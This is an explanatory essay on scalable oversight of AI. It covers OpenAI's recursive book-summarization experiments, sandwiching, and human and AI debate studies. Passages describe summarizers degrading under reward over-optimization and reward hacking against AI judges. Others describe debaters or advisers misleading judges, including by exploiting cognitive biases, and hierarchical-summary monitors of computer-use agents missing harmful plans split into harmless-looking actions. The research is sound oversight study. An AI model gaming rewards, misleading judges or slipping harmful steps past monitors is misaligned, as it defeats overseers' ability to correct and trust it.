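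*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method in which people use AI assistants to judge a more capable system. The example was training a system to write fantasy novels. A judge would normally have to read every novel, but assistants could summarize the plot, follow the characters' development and assess the prose. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the system it helped to train.

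Book summaries were a good way to test these ideas. Judging one is slow, but a person can do it by reading the book, which takes a day or two. With economic policy, researchers might wait years for the results and still disagree about what caused them. Summarizing a book is also easy to divide into parts, because a program can cut the book into sections without understanding it, and every part is the same task of summarizing a piece of text.

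### Training on short posts

OpenAI began with texts that raters could read in full. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize posts from the social network Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. Raters read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The researchers collected about 65,000 of these comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which is a program that predicts raters' choices by giving each summary a score. If two summaries score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the one scoring *a* is

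P = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is 73%. The summarizer then practiced writing summaries and adjusted itself to earn higher scores, a process called reinforcement learning. To stop it from drifting too far from ordinary writing, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

reward = *a* − β × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the summarizer being trained would write this summary, *q* is the probability that it would have done so before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.02 and reinforcement learning has made the summary 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.14.

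The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what raters want. OpenAI found that summaries eventually got worse as the summarizer was optimized for higher scores. In one example, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and a summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. The posters' summaries were often poor, so they were fairly easy to beat.

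The quality of the ratings probably mattered more for later work. In an earlier project, raters had given high scores to summaries that the researchers considered mediocre, and the model had learned to write mediocre summaries. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions and regularly compared judgments with them. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These checks were practical because a researcher could read a whole post in a few minutes at most. OpenAI said it next wanted to try tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, such as questions that take a lot of research to verify.

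### Summarizing the summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the method to books, mostly novels. They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. A book of over 100,000 words had to go through several rounds:

1. A program splits the book into sections of about 600 tokens. An average book has about 200.
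2. The model summarizes each section in up to 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of earlier sections, as many as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring section summaries, and the model condenses them into a summary of up to 192 tokens.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time, and the model condenses those. This continues until one summary of the whole book remains.

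According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model condensed the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* into 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words. It then condensed those into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and those into a final summary of 116 words.

Training followed the method used to summarize Reddit posts. Raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. Each task covered one step, and raters judged a summary only against the text the model had just condensed. At the final step, that text was a few summaries of large parts of the book. Raters had to choose the version that better condensed those summaries, whether or not the summaries were true to the book.

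This made rating much faster. At any step, a rater could write a summary or make three comparisons in 10 to 15 minutes. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary of it took over an hour more. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated that working with whole books would have taken more than 50 times as long per data point. In the time raters spent producing about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, they could have covered at most 2,000 books.

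The 50-fold figure is based on one data point per reading of a book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one reading could produce several, although they found it hard to get one person to write several distinct summaries of the same book. A model would also probably learn less from fifty comparisons about one novel than from one comparison about each of fifty novels.

Raters began with summaries of the opening sections of books, because every later step depended on those summaries being reasonable. They then judged summaries that combined the opening sections, and finally steps from anywhere in a book. A model trained only on the opening part, about 6% of an average book, summarized whole books about as well as models trained on all parts. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for oversight because it suggests that judgments of a small, easily checked part of a task can train a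 model to do the rest.

### Testing the summaries on people who had read the books

The researchers needed to test the final summaries on books that were new to the model. GPT-3 could already answer questions about a standard set of books and film scripts roughly as well as the best published systems, without being given any of the text. So they chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads, all published too late to be in GPT-3's training data.

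Two raters read each book and wrote their own summaries. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Each model wrote three summaries per book, with the text split at different points. The two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. Most scored lower, and the average was well below that of the human summaries. With 120 summaries per model, 5% is only six, so the method could occasionally produce a good summary, but a reader should not have expected one.

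All six nonfiction books ranked among the top 11 of the 40 by average score. Fiction seems to have been harder to summarize, as the researchers expected when they chose to train mainly on novels. Raters most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones. Many summaries also missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

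A summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* scored 2 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. According to the summary, Mo died in the crash and later noticed her mother standing alone at a wedding. The summary also misidentified Finn's brother Oz as the brother of another character, Vance, a mistake that readers could not detect from the summary alone.

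### Errors that the individual steps didn't reveal

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries from any of the individual steps. The people scoring whole books knew what had happened in them, while those scoring a single step saw only that step's input. Readers gave human-written summaries about 6 on average, so harsh scoring doesn't explain the low scores.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate across steps. If 95% of the statements in each summary are faithful to its immediate input, and no later step corrects an error, then about 81% of the statements in the final summary would be faithful to the book after four steps (0.95⁴). A rater at any single step would find only one unfaithful statement in 20.

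One such error came from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. That section summary then became part of the evidence raters used to judge the next step. Under their instructions, a later summary that repeated the proposal would be accurate, and one that omitted it would seem to have missed a major event.

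Something similar probably happened with *Romeo and Juliet*. In the final summary in OpenAI's published sample, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. The error likely came from his speech to the poison, "Come, cordial and not poison, go with me to Juliet's grave", which can sound like a plan to poison her when read without the surrounding scenes. The mistake survived every later round and became one of the main events in the 116-word final summary.

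A person can often use the model's intermediate summaries to trace a suspicious statement back to the passage it came from. This works best for isolated facts and is less useful for omissions.

Some omissions happen even if every step is done well. A novel may show a couple growing to resent each other through a curt reply in one chapter and a forgotten birthday in another. Each detail is too minor to include in a short summary of its section, so a good summary omits it and a fair rater approves. The model then has no evidence of the resentment when it summarizes the whole book. Wu and colleagues cite such slowly developing themes as a case that splitting the book may never handle well. Mystery novels cause a related problem when the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end.

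The researchers considered letting raters look up the original text when a step's input was confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because it would have complicated the software and made the work harder, and because their models couldn't take in enough text to do the same. Raters also agreed with each other less when they found the summaries they were given incoherent, which made their ratings less reliable. This may partly explain why training on the later steps was disappointing. The last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it, though the researchers couldn't rule out a bug or chance as the cause.

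### Does human effort have to grow with the book?

Paul Christiano, who managed the team with Jan Leike, said the main purpose of the research was to try out recursive oversight. He was replying to readers who saw it mainly as a way to get a model with a short memory to summarize long texts, with little relevance to AI safety. He argued that the amount of human data needed for training does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. If summaries are joined in groups of about eight, a book ten times as long needs roughly one more round of condensing. Raters would have to judge examples from that extra round, but each example would take about as long as before.

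The experiment partly supports this argument, because training on the opening part of books was enough to produce summaries of whole books. But the test books were of ordinary length, and errors had already accumulated over about four steps. A much longer text would need more steps, so its summary could be worse even if the human effort hardly increased.

The argument also applies to training a model, not to checking a particular summary. Wu and colleagues estimate that a rater needs 2.5 minutes to read a section and 1.5 more to compare two summaries of it. If checking one summary takes as long as comparing two, checking all 200 section summaries of one book would take over 13 hours. Their raters took less time than that to read a book, so checking every step would save no time. Checking only some steps is faster but can miss errors, just as judging only some of a summary's claims can.

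Christiano conceded that splitting a book this way produces worse summaries than training a model on the whole task. Better results would require the model to query other parts of the text. For example, if a character appears in chapter two but not in the summary of chapter one, the model could query a copy that was given chapter one to find out who the character is. This could have prevented some of the confusion over characters, and a query about the scene around "her hand" might have prevented the false proposal. In retrospect, Christiano thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complex ways of splitting the task, though he expected that some problems would not split cleanly even then.

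### After models could read whole books

Current models can take in an entire novel at once, so they no longer need to summarize it in pieces. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize whole books directly, because that would have required a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. Christiano had already said that extending a 2,000-token model to books was more about capabilities than alignment, and that oversight research should work with the longest texts a model can handle.

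Summarizing in pieces remains useful for texts that don't fit in the context window. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of book summaries that focus on particular aspects of a story, used it for such books. However, Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. They gave the model relevant parts of the original text, either alongside the intermediate summaries or in place of them. With Llama 3.1 models, this worked better on legal and narrative texts than ordinary merging or asking for a summary directly. Their method is similar to an option that OpenAI's researchers had set aside in 2021, except that the model, rather than the rater, consults the source.

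Larger context windows let a model read a whole book at once, but raters still can't read it all. When a model condenses a book in steps, each step produces a short text that raters can compare with the next one. A model that summarizes the whole book in one step produces no intermediate texts, so raters need citations or some other help to find the evidence.

*Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) lists the book project as its first example of training models to assist human evaluation, because the model's chapter summaries could help people judge a summary of the whole book. It then lists two other forms of help, a model that finds quotations on the web and the model-written critiques. OpenAI also warns that such assistance can amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. The false marriage proposal is a simple example of a rater using an assistant's mistake as evidence.

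Anthropic later used summaries of summaries to monitor AI models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The summaries cover records of what the models did, and the aim is to find harmful activity. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the technique in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* and call it promising but early. Dropping minor details could be a serious weakness here, because a harmful plan may consist of many actions that each look harmless, much as resentment in a novel may show only in small signs.

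This is monitoring of systems already in use, whereas OpenAI's experiment was about training them. For training, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. However, companies may use methods they haven't published.

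## How far does the lesson carry to AI output that nobody can fully check?

OpenAI knew how good its book summaries were only because it could pay people to read the 40 books. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar check for oversight research in general. Non-experts would supervise an AI system without help from experts, who would judge the results at the end. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the system's ability lies between those of the two groups.

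### Sandwiching

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the full procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts do reliably. The AI system knows enough to beat non-experts at it, but makes frequent mistakes.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the system. They can't ask experts for help or consult anything experts have written.
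3. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts judge the results.
4. The researchers improve the oversight method and try again.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with debunked studies and uninformed posts from social media. People with no medical training would try to get only sound advice from it, and doctors would then check the advice. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people can rely on them when no expert is available.

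Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and the study used questions with known answers instead of relying on experts. Some questions came from exams in specialized subjects, and others from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per story question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text.

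| Who answered | Story questions | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 49% | 57% |
| The model alone, best result | 67% | 66% |
| People with the model | 77% | 75% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 86% | 78% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 94% | 90% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Participants found it useful to ask the model for quotations and check them against the story, much as a rater checks a cited passage, but they still accepted some plausible-sounding false claims. Even when the combined vote was at the scale's maximum confidence, 12% of the story answers and 19% of the exam answers were wrong.

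These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out two others who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because people that good would not need the model. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do when overseeing a system on questions whose answers are unknown.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The model in that experiment was meant to help, but debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is designed to work even if an AI system might mislead people. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

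Researchers often test debate by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read a QuALITY story. They usually compare this with a single adviser who has also read the story and argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge doesn't know whether the adviser is arguing for the right answer.

The first experiments gave judges some access to the story. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave crowd workers 90 seconds to look through it. They were more accurate when they also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, but adding written arguments did not improve their accuracy further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five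 minutes. These judges did no better with the arguments and rebuttals than with the story and quotations alone.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Most of their debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters instead in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

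| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People with five minutes to search the story | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
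| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the first row, "no help" means judges had the story and the quotations but no arguments. Michael and colleagues didn't test unaided judges, but nearly all their judges began close to 50–50, as expected with two possible answers and no story. Khan and colleagues' 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain from 60% to 88% is approximate. People who can read the whole story get about nine in ten of these questions right.

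Accuracy alone makes the judges look better than they were. Michael and colleagues also asked them how likely each answer was, and scored them by

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said "50–50" and stopped immediately would score −1. Putting 95% on the wrong answer would score −4.3 or less. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people, but −1.16 to −1.24 in the other three conditions. They were right 74 to 80% of the time in those conditions, yet would have scored better by saying "50–50" at the start. The penalty for long sessions explains only about 0.2 of this. Much of the rest came from confident mistakes.

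### Why the results differ

The judge's access to the story probably explains much of the difference. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search for evidence themselves and had helpful quotations in both conditions, so the arguments had little to add. When the story is hidden, judges depend on the debaters for all their evidence. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Debate may therefore help here mainly by giving each side a reason to quote what the other leaves out.

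A single adviser has no such opponent. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts after sessions with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. If an adviser quotes nothing that contradicts an answer, the story may contain no such passage, or the adviser may be withholding one. Raters face the same uncertainty when they check a summary against only its cited passages.

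An opponent helps only by finding the missing passage. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common problem was that the honest side had not used important evidence. This contributed to 46% of errors in Michael and colleagues' human debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues' AI debates.

Skill also matters, and its effect depends on the format. When Khan and colleagues made their AI systems more persuasive, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after hearing a single adviser. In Michael and colleagues' study, human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. That helps explain why a single AI adviser did as well as an AI debate there. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, as 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

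The single adviser is also an easy baseline to beat, because it is wrong half the time and a useful assistant would not be. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On questions about hidden texts, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this adviser than with a debate. However, the judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debates they caught many more of the wrong answers, but also rejected more of the right ones. That can be better for oversight, because its purpose is to notice when the stronger system is mistaken.

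### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a story creates a gap in knowledge that the right quotation can close. Kenton and colleagues tested other gaps with nine sets of questions, using AI models as judges. When a text was hidden, debate improved accuracy for all but the weakest judge, though giving judges the text worked better. On questions in mathematics, logic and science with no hidden text, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer directly.

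Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, even though the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Debate can give a judge missing evidence, but the judge still has to be able to follow the reasoning.

Recent studies with human judges are somewhat more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser.

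In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Roughly half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. Each read one exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

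The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started well below 50%, so it would have improved even if everyone had dropped their first answer and guessed. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, and with that many, a final score of 57.6% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Debate seems to have weakened false beliefs, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on one judge's verdict. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

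Results for AI judges varied by model. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no particular starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Both are now old models. Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

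An overseer might trust only confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts of human judges who were at least 75% sure, 94% were correct. But this approach can fail if a debater exploits people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates that researchers had manipulated to exploit such biases, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Judges who said they knew about the bias being exploited did no better.

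### What overseers have in common with summary raters

Limited time is the clearest similarity. A session in Michael and colleagues' study was about 1,000 words long, which takes about four minutes to read at Brysbaert's average rate for fiction, compared with about 19 minutes for the story itself. Checking a 20-claim summary with a debate on each claim would mean reading 20,000 words, which would take about 77 minutes, so reading the story would be quicker. For a full-length novel, reading the debates would take far less time than reading the book, provided the debates did not have to be longer.

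Both kinds of judge also work from partial evidence. The human debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, about 170 words. Such a small extract is useful only if the judge knows it is genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a rival version of the story and the judge could not tell. They leave open whether debate would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published research on a scientific question. A rater checking a report on a hundred papers faces this problem of scale. The *DeepFact* experts caught more planted errors after seeing AI-gathered evidence, which gives some reason to think this kind of help can work for such a rater.

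Some claims are hard to settle with a short quotation. In a quarter of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with one. Readers of novels had the same trouble with claims about a book's themes. Debate is even less suited to finding omissions, because each debate begins with a question and two possible answers, so someone has to suspect that a summary left out an important event before two debaters can argue about it.

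The third similarity is that both groups rely on proxies. Summary raters use reference summaries, question lists and citations in place of the sources, and overseers use a judge's verdict in place of the truth. A model trained on raters' approval can learn to win more approval without becoming more accurate.

Debate may reduce this risk. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. Accuracy eventually collapsed when the model was trained only to get the judge's approval, but not when it was trained to argue against a copy of itself. It is still unknown whether debate training would also work on tasks whose answers nobody can verify.

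### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone who doubts a summary of a novel can pay someone to read the novel. For some AI output, paying for a reliable check is impossible because no available expert understands the work well enough. This also rules out sandwiching, which needs experts who are better than the system. Researchers can test an oversight method only where such experts exist, and then have to hope that it keeps working where they don't.

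There is some reason to doubt that the lesson carries over. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that measured oversight in four games, including debate, Mafia and a search for flaws hidden in code. Debate had the highest success rate for the same gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but in every game, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

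The difficulty is also different. A rater who looked at the chapter would have caught the false marriage proposal in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. With an advanced scientific argument, a person could have every page and still miss the error, like Kenton and colleagues' judge with the logic puzzles. Book summaries are therefore a good test of whether people can manage with too little time and evidence, but we learn much less from them about what happens when people lack the ability to understand the work.

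Some very difficult AI output is easier to check than a summary. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software verifies each step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but doesn't have to follow the whole argument to know that it is valid. A summary can't come with such a proof, because no formal rules determine which events matter most in a novel or what a character meant.

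Judging research plans is at the other extreme. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Newer models have not clearly improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

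Even the 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy. Anthropic explains that human judgment has to serve as the standard for tasks this hard to verify, so the project looked for pairs on which people agree. Researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the project kept only choices they felt strongly about. A reader who commented on the online announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might change some of their choices, but it would not show which were right. People who disagree about what happens in a novel can check the book, but to find out which of two proposals is better, someone would have to carry out both. Even then, people might disagree about which result was more valuable.
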